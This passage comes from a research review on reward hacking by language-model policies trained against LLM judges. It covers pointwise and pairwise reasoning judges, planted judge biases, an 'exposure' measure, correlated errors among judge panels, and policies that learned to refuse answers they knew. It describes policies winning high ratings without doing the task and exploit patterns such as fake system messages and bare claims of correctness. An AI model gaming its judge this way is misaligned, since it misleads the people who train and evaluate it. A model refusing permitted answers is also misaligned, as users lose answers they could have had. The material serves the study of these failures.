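With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The reward and the gold judge's score went up together, which is a success by the usual standard for such experiments.

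The team read the outputs and found that they earned the high ratings without doing the task. One of the policies, the Llama model trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. That score put it just above DeepSeek-R1 and just below OpenAI's o3, both far stronger models. The policies that started from Qwen models scored lower.

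The gold judge's prompt already warned it about outputs written to get a high score. Liu and colleagues added warnings about this particular behaviour and changed the prompt in several other ways, but the gold judge still rated the outputs highly.

### Distillation, rubrics and longer reasoning

To find out why the reasoning judges had such different effects, the team varied how it trained them. One variation trained the judges with GRPO alone, without distilling the gold judge's reasoning. Another gave a judge without reasoning a rubric that the gold judge had written for each request. The table shows each judge's agreement on the fixed test and how the gold judge's scores for the policies changed by the end of training.

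| Judge | Agreement | Gold judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, reasoning without distillation | 0.85 | Fell |
| 4 billion, distilled reasoning | 0.86 | Rose |
| 8 billion, reasoning without distillation | 0.86 | Fell |
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 0.88 | Fell |
| 8 billion, distilled reasoning | 0.89 | Rose |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Fell |

The judge with the highest agreement on the fixed test produced ordinary reward hacking, while the 4-billion-parameter distilled judge, with lower agreement, produced policies that the gold judge rated highly. Distillation, rather than agreement, distinguishes the two cases. A likely explanation is that a judge which imitates the gold judge's reasoning also acquires its weaknesses, so a policy that exploits the distilled judge also exploits the gold judge.

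The amount of reasoning mattered too. The team distilled three 8-billion-parameter judges from the gold judge's short, medium and long reasoning. These judges wrote 43, 200 and 982 tokens on average, and their agreement with the gold judge was 0.80, 0.86 and 0.89. Policies trained against the short-reasoning judge showed the worst reward hacking, and those trained against the long-reasoning judge got the best ratings from the gold judge. Liu and colleagues conclude that more reasoning is crucial for training stronger policies. However, the policies that were strongest by this measure produced outputs that didn't do the task, so the result shows only that longer reasoning kept the small judge closer to the gold judge.

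A penalty for drifting away from the original policy did not help either. The team tried four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, with the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, and every run ended in reward hacking. Tong and colleagues used the weakest of these, 0.001, for Scientific Thinker. In the earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues, such a penalty affected the gold score much as stopping training early did.

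### The pairwise version

These judges scored each answer alone. Liu and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter judges to choose the better of two answers, again with and without reasoning. The policy, the same Llama model, wrote eight answers to each request, and each answer's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won, as in Scientific Thinker. The average of these rewards never changes, so the team tracked progress by comparing the policy's answers with GPT-4o's.

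The reasoning judge matched the gold judge's choice on 94.8% of test pairs, and the judge without reasoning on 90.0%. Training against the second again led to severe reward hacking. The policy trained against the first did very well in the gold judge's comparisons, and also on Arena-Hard:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama policy, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
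| Llama policy, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |

Liu and colleagues attribute these scores to outputs that mislead the judge, as they did with the pointwise version. The pairwise policy was much more successful on the hard prompts, which include software engineering and mathematics questions. Arena-Hard also compares two answers at a time, so a policy that has learned to win comparisons may have an advantage there. But the pairwise judge was twice as large as the pointwise one, and there was only one run of each, so it's unclear how much the format contributed.

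The scores in the table include the benchmark's correction for style. Without it, the pairwise policy won 99.2% and 97.2% of the time, ahead of all 28 models on the benchmark's list. The correction removed only a small part of the advantage. Controls for length and formatting may reduce the biases researchers have measured in ordinary answers, but they don't make a judge hard to mislead.

Pairwise training took about six times as long as pointwise training on the same hardware, so the team didn't run larger experiments. Despite the extra time, pairwise training didn't protect against either kind of failure.

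These policies answered general requests, not requests for research ideas, and they trained for far longer than Scientific Thinker did. Each had written at least 700,000 answers by step 700, when the gold judge's scores began to climb quickly in some runs. Scientific Thinker probably didn't reach this stage, because it wrote only 32,000 ideas in its whole training and the published examples propose research. A longer run against the same judge might reach it.

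### Why a second judge can make the same mistakes

GPT-4.1 had no part in training the policy that scored 89.6%. It came from a different model family than the small judge, compared answers instead of scoring them, and was given different requests. For these reasons it would normally count as an independent check, but it still gave the policy high marks.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems in a format that left little room for reasoning, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on those judgements. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou trained the model using the answer key instead, the gap between acceptance and accuracy did not grow.

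Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma, all three must accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the run in which the panel of three did best. Averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training, and it accepted correct answers only about eight percentage points more often. Training the policy against the panel's unanimous verdict didn't solve the problem either.

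Zhou argues that judges without an answer key all respond to how plausible an answer looks, so making an answer more plausible makes it more acceptable to all of them. If so, their mistakes are not independent, and an answer that misleads one of three judges is more likely to mislead the others. The jury that assessed Scientific Thinker may have the same weakness.

The problem was much smaller when the policy could reason step by step and got most answers right, because it then had few wrong answers to make convincing. Making the judge commit to its own answer first was also an effective remedy. Zhou found that a judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers this way, compared with 71.9% when it was told to recompute the answer while checking the one it was given.

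That remedy works for a mathematics problem because there is one answer, which the judge can compare with the policy's. A request for a research idea has many good answers, so an idea that differs from the judge's may still be good. The protection can be much weaker on open-ended tasks, such as those in Arena-Hard. The benchmark's instructions for the hard prompts already tell the judge to write its own answer before assessing the others, but the pairwise Llama policy still scored 86.2%.

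### What a judge's test score can predict

A judge's accuracy before training still somewhat predicts its later errors. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on mathematics problems in 12 combinations of policy and judge, again without showing the judge the correct answers. Judges that were initially better at telling the policy's right answers from its wrong ones tended to accept fewer wrong answers later that they would have rejected at the start. The rank correlation was −0.69, but with only 12 combinations the true value could be anywhere from −0.94 to −0.14.

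The relation was too weak to help choose between similar judges. The next table shows three judges of about the same size, each used to train the same half-billion-parameter policy. The second column gives the chance that the judge scored a correct answer above a wrong one before training.

| Judge | Correct answer scored higher | Wrong answers accepted at the start | After 100–150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
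| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.5% | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2% | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 82.9% | 27% | 89% |

The Llama and OLMo judges looked almost the same before training, but afterward the OLMo judge accepted 13 percentage points more of the wrong answers. No combination of policy and judge improved the policy's accuracy on new problems by more than four points, too little to distinguish from chance.

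Wang tested the judges on answers from the policies they would later train, which is a more relevant test than a general benchmark. Accuracy on the public benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025) predicts well how a reward model will do at choosing the best of several finished answers, but for reinforcement learning it also matters whether the policy and the reward model come from the same model family. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy on this benchmark correlated negatively with how much policies improved in training, and that accuracy on prompts from the training set was a better predictor.

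Even a test on the right prompts becomes outdated as the policy changes. Liu and colleagues drew their 738 test answers from the same collection as the judges' training data, and the judges did well on them. By step 1,000, the policies were writing answers unlike anything in that collection. A developer could periodically retest the judge on recent outputs, but the labels would have to come from people or experiments, since another model may share the judge's mistakes.

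### Where reasoning judges helped

Reasoning judges can also produce real improvement. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) describe RLLM, a method also developed at Meta. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge on 18,774 mathematics answers written by the policy it would later reward, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. GPT-OSS-120B labelled each answer right or wrong. The judge then rewarded the policy's answers to 3,000 problems without seeing the correct answers.

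The policy's average score on five mathematics competitions rose from 35.20% to 43.41%. The problems have known answers, so the policy could not have gained eight points by writing more persuasively. The table shows the same policy's scores with other sources of reward.

| Source of reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 35.20% |
| Best conventional reward model | 36.12% |
| The original policy as judge | 38.84% |
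| 32-billion-parameter judge, untrained | 41.88% |
| Same judge, trained on answers from a Llama model | 41.08% |
| Same judge, trained on answers from a larger Qwen3 model | 40.41% |
| Same judge, trained on the policy's own answers | 43.41% |

Most of the gain came from using a large model that reasons. Training the judge on the policy's own answers added only 1.5 points, a small margin for competitions with about 30 problems each. Training it on other models' answers made it more accurate on such answers but no more useful as a reward, which supports testing judges on the policy's own outputs.

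Aggarwal and colleagues consider it essential that the judge be much more capable than the policy. Their judge was almost 20 times as large as the policy, whereas the Llama policy that did so well on Arena-Hard was twice the size of its pointwise judge. Wang's 12 combinations could not separate the effect of this gap from that of the judge's own accuracy. The task probably also contributed to the better result, because a strong model can often solve a competition problem itself, without relying on how convincing the policy's answer looks.

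RLLM also improved open-ended answers. For these, the 1.7-billion-parameter model judged its own answers, comparing every pair in both orders. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 37.5% to 43.9%, but only to 40.1% when it scored the answers separately. Its score on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts rose from 6.9% to 14.7%. These tasks are closer to research ideas than mathematics is, and the results favour comparison. But the evaluators were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 is the model that gave about 90% to outputs that didn't do the task.

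## Which flaws of a judge a model learns to exploit first

Liu and colleagues learned what their policies were doing only by reading the outputs. A judge can have dozens of flaws, and a developer who could predict which one a policy would exploit could fix that one first. Two groups studied this question in 2026. Wang and colleagues, who split a judge's score into quality, bias and noise, planted one known bias at a time and recorded when the policy began to exploit it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) worked with flaws that real judges already had and predicted before training which one the policy would exploit first.

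### Planting a bias in a clean judge

In the environment that Wang and colleagues built, called CHERRL, two judges look at every output. Both are copies of a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters. The clean judge scores the output against a rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other judge checks only whether the output has one chosen feature. The policy trains on the sum:

reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

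Here b is 1 if the output has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A mediocre answer with a clean score of 0.4 gets 0.9 if it has the feature, which beats a good answer with a clean score of 0.8 that lacks it. The team recorded the clean score separately, so they could see hacking as it happened. The clean judge surely has biases too, but in a small check its scores differed from two researchers' scores by only 0.095 on average.

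The four planted biases favoured certain words, a warm tone, praise of the answer within the answer, and a fixed three-part structure. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with GRPO once for each bias on each of two tasks, following detailed instructions and answering health questions. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. It didn't learn the warm tone when following instructions or the fixed structure when answering health questions, probably because it rarely wrote that way on those tasks.

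The team dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring outputs with the feature were both high. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds for the two measures and used the step that came up most often.

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
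| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed structure | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

### Why some biases took longer to find

Wang and colleagues call the speed with which a policy finds a bias its discoverability. They explain it by whether the feature tends to appear in good answers early in training, before any hacking. The odds ratio in the table measures this over the first 60 steps, counting an answer as good if its clean score is above 0.5:

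odds ratio = odds of the feature among good answers / odds of the feature among poor answers

If 20% of good answers end warmly (odds of 1 to 4) and 10% of poor answers do (odds of 1 to 9), the odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common in poor ones.

On each task, the policy learned to exploit the biases in the order of their odds ratios, probably because training makes good answers more common, along with whatever features they have. Self-praise appeared more often in poor answers, whose low clean scores would have offset part of the bonus for self-praise.

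This pattern rests on only six runs, though, and the team's own follow-up weakens it. They repeated two of the settings with a bonus of 0.3 and again with 1.0. Both times, the fixed structure in the instruction task had a higher odds ratio than the favoured words in the health task (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87), yet the policy took over 180 steps longer to exploit it. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differ, but something besides the odds ratio must matter. Frequency is one candidate, since a feature found in one answer out of a thousand can have a high odds ratio and still give the algorithm almost nothing to reinforce.

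### How fast a bias spreads once found

The second measure, exploitability, is how quickly the policy amplifies a bias after the onset. In five of the six hacked runs, all except the one with the fixed structure, use of the feature grew by at least 40% within 100 steps. Wang and colleagues suspected that the small policy could not easily produce the fixed structure, so they prompted the untrained model directly for each feature. It produced the favoured words every time, the warm tone 99% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the fixed structure only 66% of the time.

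The fixed structure took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of outputs, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. In the health task, the favoured words went from 20% to 60% in under 30 steps. The difficulty of the structure is a plausible explanation for its slower spread, but the experiment had only one slow bias, so this isn't established.

Hacking also made the policies worse at their tasks. Every hacked policy scored lower on its task's benchmark than the policy trained on the clean score alone. In the instruction task, all three hacked policies ended below the untrained model's score of 31.7. In the health task, only the self-praising policy fell below the untrained model, scoring 36.1 against 42.8. Some of this damage would have been missed on a general chatbot benchmark. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy from the instruction task scored 10.5, higher than the cleanly trained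 policy's 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the habits it learned happened to suit the evaluator.

They also built an agent that reads training logs and estimates when the hacking began, without being given the clean score or told which bias to look for. It compares early and late outputs, guesses what has changed and then searches the steps in between. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average and by 82 at worst, for the structure bias, which spread slowly. Simpler monitors that read a fixed sample of steps missed the hacking in three of the six runs. At about five cents per run, the agent seems well worth using, although it can detect hacking only after the policy has started to change.

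### Exposure

CHERRL shows how a policy exploits a bias when there is one to find. A real judge has many flaws at once, and the worst of them is harmless as long as the policy never writes an output that triggers it. A flaw also does nothing if the policy triggers it constantly but the judge nearly always notices. Lyu and colleagues therefore combine the two factors in a single number:

exposure = outputs per step × share of outputs with the pattern × share of those the judge wrongly accepts

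This is the expected number of undeserved rewards a pattern receives per step at the start of training. For example, a run might have 256 outputs per step and a judge with two flaws.

| Pattern | Share of outputs | Wrongly accepted | Undeserved rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 60% | 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.1 |
| B | 0.5% | 90% | 256 × 0.005 × 0.9 = 1.2 |

The policy will probably exploit A before B, because exploiting A yields reward almost three times as fast. Testing only the judge would make B seem the greater concern.

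Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge saw the correct answer and decided whether the policy's answer matched it. Small judges sometimes accept responses that contain no answer, such as stray symbols, a bare assertion of correctness, a fake system message or the opening of a solution with nothing after it. The team collected 14 such patterns and tried each on seven judges with 471 problems. One judge accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of the problems, while another accepted one of the patterns on about 90%.

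The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses, too rarely for any of them to take hold within a run of 300 steps. The team therefore seeded the patterns before the reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, replacing some with the patterns, each at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. They made three starting policies and rotated the rates, so that every pattern was rare in one policy and common in another while the judge's bias toward it stayed the same.

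The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest rate of wrong acceptance in only six of these runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in two. In five runs, neither was true.

The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict whether it would be exploited. On hard problems, a judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited with all three starting policies, while the model it had been fine-tuned from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited with only one. The rate of wrong acceptance scored only six out of 12, but it was better at separating exploited patterns from unexploited ones. In the 24 runs with the team's four main judges, an exploited pattern had a higher rate than an unexploited one about 94% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure. Testing the judge alone therefore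 gives a reasonable list of dangerous flaws, but it does not reliably predict which one a model will exploit first.

Six more runs resembled the worked example. Each starting policy had two seeded patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure was lower on one of exposure's two factors. In one run, the patterns made up 2.1% and 0.6% of outputs, and the judge accepted them 61% and 90% of the time. The first had an exposure of 3.3 and the second 1.4, and the policy began to exploit the first at step 60. The team's recorded prediction was step 82, with a range from 44 to 153. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with higher exposure.

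Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, doubling the exposure about halved the number of steps before exploitation, and models did not learn to exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

### Why exploitation happened only on hard prompts

Lyu and colleagues trained on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. With seeded patterns, exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones.

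GRPO's advantage formula explains most of this. If the judge accepts a share q of the outputs in a group, giving them 1 and the others 0, the group's mean is q and its standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). The advantage of an accepted output is therefore √((1 − q)/q). For a group of eight:

| Outputs accepted | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
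| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Training reinforces an empty response that the judge wrongly accepts more strongly on hard problems, where it may be the only success in its group, than on easy ones, where it is one success among many. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems.

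The failed attempts matter as well. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability a, the pattern's average advantage is

(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

For a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time, this is +1.0 when q is 0.2 and −0.1 when q is 0.65. Exploiting the flaw is therefore better than an ordinary attempt on hard problems and slightly worse on easy ones. The hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole contrast, but given this arithmetic, it is the obvious explanation.

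The formula also explains why the first exploited pattern doesn't always last. As it spreads, q rises towards the rate at which the judge accepts it, and its average advantage shrinks to zero. A pattern with a higher acceptance rate still has a positive advantage if the policy still writes it. In four of the six two-pattern runs, the policy first exploited the pattern it wrote more often but the judge accepted at a lower rate. In three of those four, the other pattern, whose exposure before training had been only 0.9 to 1.5, had replaced it by step 300.

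Fixing one flaw in a judge may achieve little. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited another pattern instead, starting only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

### When easy prompts are not safe

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports a different effect of difficulty. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote short texts under constraints that a program checked, and the reward included a hidden bonus for an unrelated word. When the constraints were so strict that the task score stayed near zero, it took 38 steps for half of the outputs to contain the word. It took 47 or 51 steps when the task was so easy that the score was perfect from the start, and longest, 58 and 77 steps, when the model could steadily improve at the task itself.

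The two results are consistent because the rewards were built differently. In the mathematics experiment, a correct answer already earned the full reward, so an exploit could not increase it. Prime Intellect's bonus was added to the task score. If every output does the task perfectly, only the hidden word changes the reward, so it determines the entire advantage. Comparative judging of research ideas is more like the second case, since a catchy name can help a strong idea as well as a weak one.

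Prime Intellect also found no frequency low enough to be safe. In a simpler version of the task, a word that the untrained model used in 1.6% of its stories appeared in half of them after 18 training steps. Another word, initially used in 0.16% of stories, appeared in 48% after 100 steps, and its use was still rising. Lyu and colleagues' limit of 1.92 evidently does not hold in general. Prime Intellect used a learning rate 100 times as high as theirs, which could easily explain the difference.

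Coding experiments confirm that such settings matter. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) analysed 325 training runs in which a policy could earn full reward without solving the programming problem. Policies that cheated more at the start sometimes took longer to reach the point where half of their outputs cheated. Sampling more outputs per prompt made policies reach that point sooner, as expected from the exposure formula. Ordering the prompts from easy to hard could also do so, and Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because it leaves the hard prompts, which have few honest successes, for the end. They fitted a simulator to runs with a small model and used it to choose better prompt orders for a larger one. These orders delayed the point at which cheating took over by an average of 97% compared with standard orders. Exposure can be used to rank the flaws of one judge for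 one policy, but estimating when exploitation will take over requires some earlier runs in the same environment.

### Auditing a comparative judge of research ideas

Nobody has measured exposure for a judge that compares research ideas. The mathematics experiments used seeded patterns, one small policy and answers that were plainly right or wrong, so their result may not hold for research ideas. If it does, an audit before training would still need to measure how often the policy's ideas have a given trait and how much that trait helps an idea win when it shouldn't.

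The first step would be to list traits to test. Invented results, memorable names and superfluous components are obvious candidates from the systems that reward ideas and plans. Bold claims of novelty are another. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* describes a test on 26 pairs of proposals, each containing the original authors' next version of an idea and a model's rewrite. A judge that read only the text rated the authors' version more novel in 19 pairs and the rewrite more novel in three. When a judge looked up earlier literature for each claimed novelty, the count was 13 to nine. In another comparison, the text-only judge credited novelty to a system whose claims were bolder and had never been checked.

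Traits that nobody thought of are harder to catch. After several ChatGPT models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, OpenAI compared training outputs for the same task with and without these words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy personality had scored the outputs with the words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This comparison needs only outputs and verdicts, so a developer could run a similar check before training. The developer could have the starting policy write several ideas for each prompt, run the judge and see which words and features are most common among the winners.

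A feature that correlates with winning may only correlate with good ideas, so the next step would be to add the feature deliberately and see whether the verdict changes. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with pairs of ordinary answers. For each trait, such as a confident tone, a model wrote the trait into the worse answer and toned it down in the better one. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, 18% of the verdicts that had been correct changed for a confident tone and 22% for attractive formatting. Here too, accuracy was a poor guide to how easily a judge could be swayed. Two reward models were both about 83% accurate on the original pairs, but across all the traits tested on them, one lost 11% of its correct verdicts and the other 23%.

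*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) studies how changing a research idea's style while keeping its content affects a judge's scores, rankings and selection of the best ideas. An audit for training could use the same kind of rewriting to make two versions of one idea, with and without the trait being tested, and show them to the judge in both orders. If the two are equally good, the version with the trait should win half the time, and anything above that is an undeserved preference. People who know the field would have to confirm that the versions are equally good, because an added detail can improve a proposal.

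The frequency of the trait needs a small adjustment. In a comparison, a trait can only make a difference if one idea has it and the other doesn't. With a share p of ideas having the trait, this is true of 2p(1 − p) of the pairs. A step with 256 ideas in groups of eight has 896 comparisons, which gives the following for two invented traits:

| Trait | Share of ideas | Comparisons where only one idea has it | Its win rate there | Undeserved wins per step |
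|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorable name | 20% | 287 | 60% | 29 |
| Bold claim of novelty | 1% | 18 | 70% | 4 |

The judge favors bold claims more than invented names, but the policy would probably learn to invent names first. Bold claims could still become dominant later, as the more readily accepted patterns did in mathematics.

Prompt difficulty would have a different effect with share-of-wins rewards, because a group's average is always one half and a lone success on a hard prompt gets no extra advantage. The dangerous prompts are more likely to be those where the judge detects little difference in quality between the eight ideas, so an audit should use ideas the policy has written for its own training prompts.

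Such an audit of ten traits, with 500 pairs per trait judged in both orders, would take 10,000 judge calls, less than a tenth of the 112,000 comparisons that one pass of Scientific Thinker's training requires. The developer could then repair the flaws that cause the most undeserved wins, for example by training the judge on pairs with planted traits, which made judges less sensitive to those traits in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. The developer would need to repeat the measurements on the repaired judge, and again during training as the policy's habits change.

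Even a careful audit could miss traits that are very rare at the start of training. If the policy produces a trait once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 4,000 ideas will probably not contain it, but a long run will give it many chances to be rewarded. Someone would therefore still have to read the winning ideas during training.

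## What a trained model inherits from its judge on new questions

Reading the winning ideas shows what a policy does on its training prompts. Later it will propose ideas on topics the judge never saw, and some of the judge's mistakes may not carry over. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder report 814 training runs that tested which mistakes carry over. Their policies had to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", so the researchers could check nearly every answer.

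### Answering or abstaining

The policies were Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each was trained with GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions and then answered about 750 new ones. An answer received a reward of 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" received 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

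The judges were five open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. Each was given a question and a proposed answer, but not the correct answer, and returned a probability that the proposed answer was right. Accepting every answer rated above 50% let through so many wrong ones that the policies hardly learned to abstain, so Yue and Vance raised the threshold. The table shows the effect for one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, and the Llama policy. The last column gives the share of former states' capitals, such as Belgrade for Yugoslavia, that the policy could name before training but refused to name afterwards.

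| Threshold | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | "I don't know" on new questions | Known capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80% | 49% | 13% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 18% | 26% | 26% | 42% |
| 0.94 | 49% | 6% | 42% | 48% | 88% |
| 0.98 | 37% | 2% | 56% | 61% | 98% |

Much of this rejection follows from the judge's low acceptance rate. About 83% of Llama's answers were right, so any judge that accepts only 37% of all the answers has to reject more than half of the right ones. But the judge still determines which right answers it rejects, and that mattered a great deal.

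### What stayed behind

Policies learned the wrong answers that their judges rewarded, but only for questions they had trained on. On those questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, compared with 3 points more often on new questions. The policies had memorised the wrong answers by training on the same questions several times. Scientific Thinker trained on each seed paper only once, so it had little opportunity to memorise answers this way.

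Trained policies also inherited little of the judge's knowledge. As a baseline, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each new question from the untrained policy and had it abstain where the samples agreed least. When both abstained equally often, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline on a 100-point scale. Those trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained with a judge that saw the correct answers scored 1.0 above. The three graders' knowledge added about one corrected answer per hundred new questions. The researchers' explanation is that a reward can only select among answers the policy already gives, and the judge is absent when the policy answers a new question.

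These results depend on a fairly strong penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty's coefficient is 200 times Scientific Thinker's. Without the penalty, between 22% and 94% of the answers to new questions changed.

### Twelve answers and a lost category

Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 correctly, but at the strictest threshold the Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. For example, it gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being right for the Roman Republic, below the 98% threshold. On new questions after training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known, but only 1% of present-day capitals. When the words "I don't know" were blocked, policies trained with the strict judges gave the right capital for about 95% of the questions they had refused, so they hadn't forgotten the answers.

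To test whether the twelve verdicts caused the loss, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections into a fixed list and changed only those twelve verdicts. The list accepted about as many answers as the answer key. With all twelve accepted, Llama refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals, and with all twelve rejected it refused 90%. Each condition had three runs, and the two sets of results didn't overlap. With a stricter list, rejecting four of the twelve raised refusals from 31% to 85%. The Qwen policy was less sensitive, with refusals rising from 15% to 41% with four rejections and to 81% with eight.

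A developer watching the usual figures could easily miss this. In the lenient test, the policies that lost the category said "I don't know" to 6% of new questions, compared with 8% for the others, and scored only 2.6 points lower overall. The strict judges changed which known answers the policies withheld, but the total stayed about the same, at 25.5 per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies that were trained with random rejections and abstained equally often.

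The policies also exaggerated differences in how often their judges rejected correct answers. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about capitals of former states and 46% of those about present-day capitals. After training with that judge, Llama refused 89% of questions about the former-state capitals but only 5% of those about the present-day ones.

Trained models also carried their judge's preferences about form over to new questions. When the grader rewarded long answers, the trained model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Such preferences can be useful. Training with one judge led Llama to answer in full sentences on one dataset, and about a third of the answers it had previously got wrong became correct.

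To compare these effects, the researchers divided each effect on new questions by its size on training questions.

| What the grader rewarded or rejected | Share carried over |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers chosen arbitrarily | 0.01 |
| Wrong answers that one judge accepts | 0.09 |
| Right answers that a strict judge rejects | 0.17–0.27 |
| Long answers | 0.67 |
| Right answers to certain types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

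The pattern makes sense if a policy can apply a learned behaviour only when the question or the form of its own answer triggers it.

### A jury with the same doubt

A natural safeguard is to let several judges vote. Yue and Vance trained policies on the majority verdict of all five judges, set to accept 35% of answers. The majority verdict separated right answers from wrong ones better than the individual judges did. It still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve, and the policies refused 85% of the known former-state capitals with Qwen and 95% with Llama. When one of four judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three usually did too. A more lenient majority vote rejected only two of the twelve for Qwen and four for Llama, fewer than most comparable single judges, but Yue and Vance didn't train with it.

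Other work suggests that such overlap is normal. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide how one sentence relates to another, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 people. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation *r*, their votes are worth

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With *k* = 9 and *r* = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. On pairs of chatbot answers, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes, and the panel's accuracy of 92.7% was below the best single judge's 95.5%.

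Choosing judges from different companies barely reduced the correlation between them, which averaged 0.39 across companies and 0.44 within them. The overall correlation rose when the judges reasoned before answering. On similar tasks, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 judges were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes. Using better models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations among more accurate models. Human errors overlap too, but Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth four to six independent votes.

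Juries sometimes help. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), where models rated debate speeches, combining three weak judges improved the result by about five points, but combining strong ones had no effect. Li and colleagues replaced one or two of a panel's most accurate members with weaker models that made different mistakes, which raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a system that picks a jury for each item. It beat fixed juries and the best single judge, which varied by task. For research ideas, it is hard to tell which judges make different mistakes, because that requires ideas whose quality is already known.

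### From kinds of question to kinds of idea

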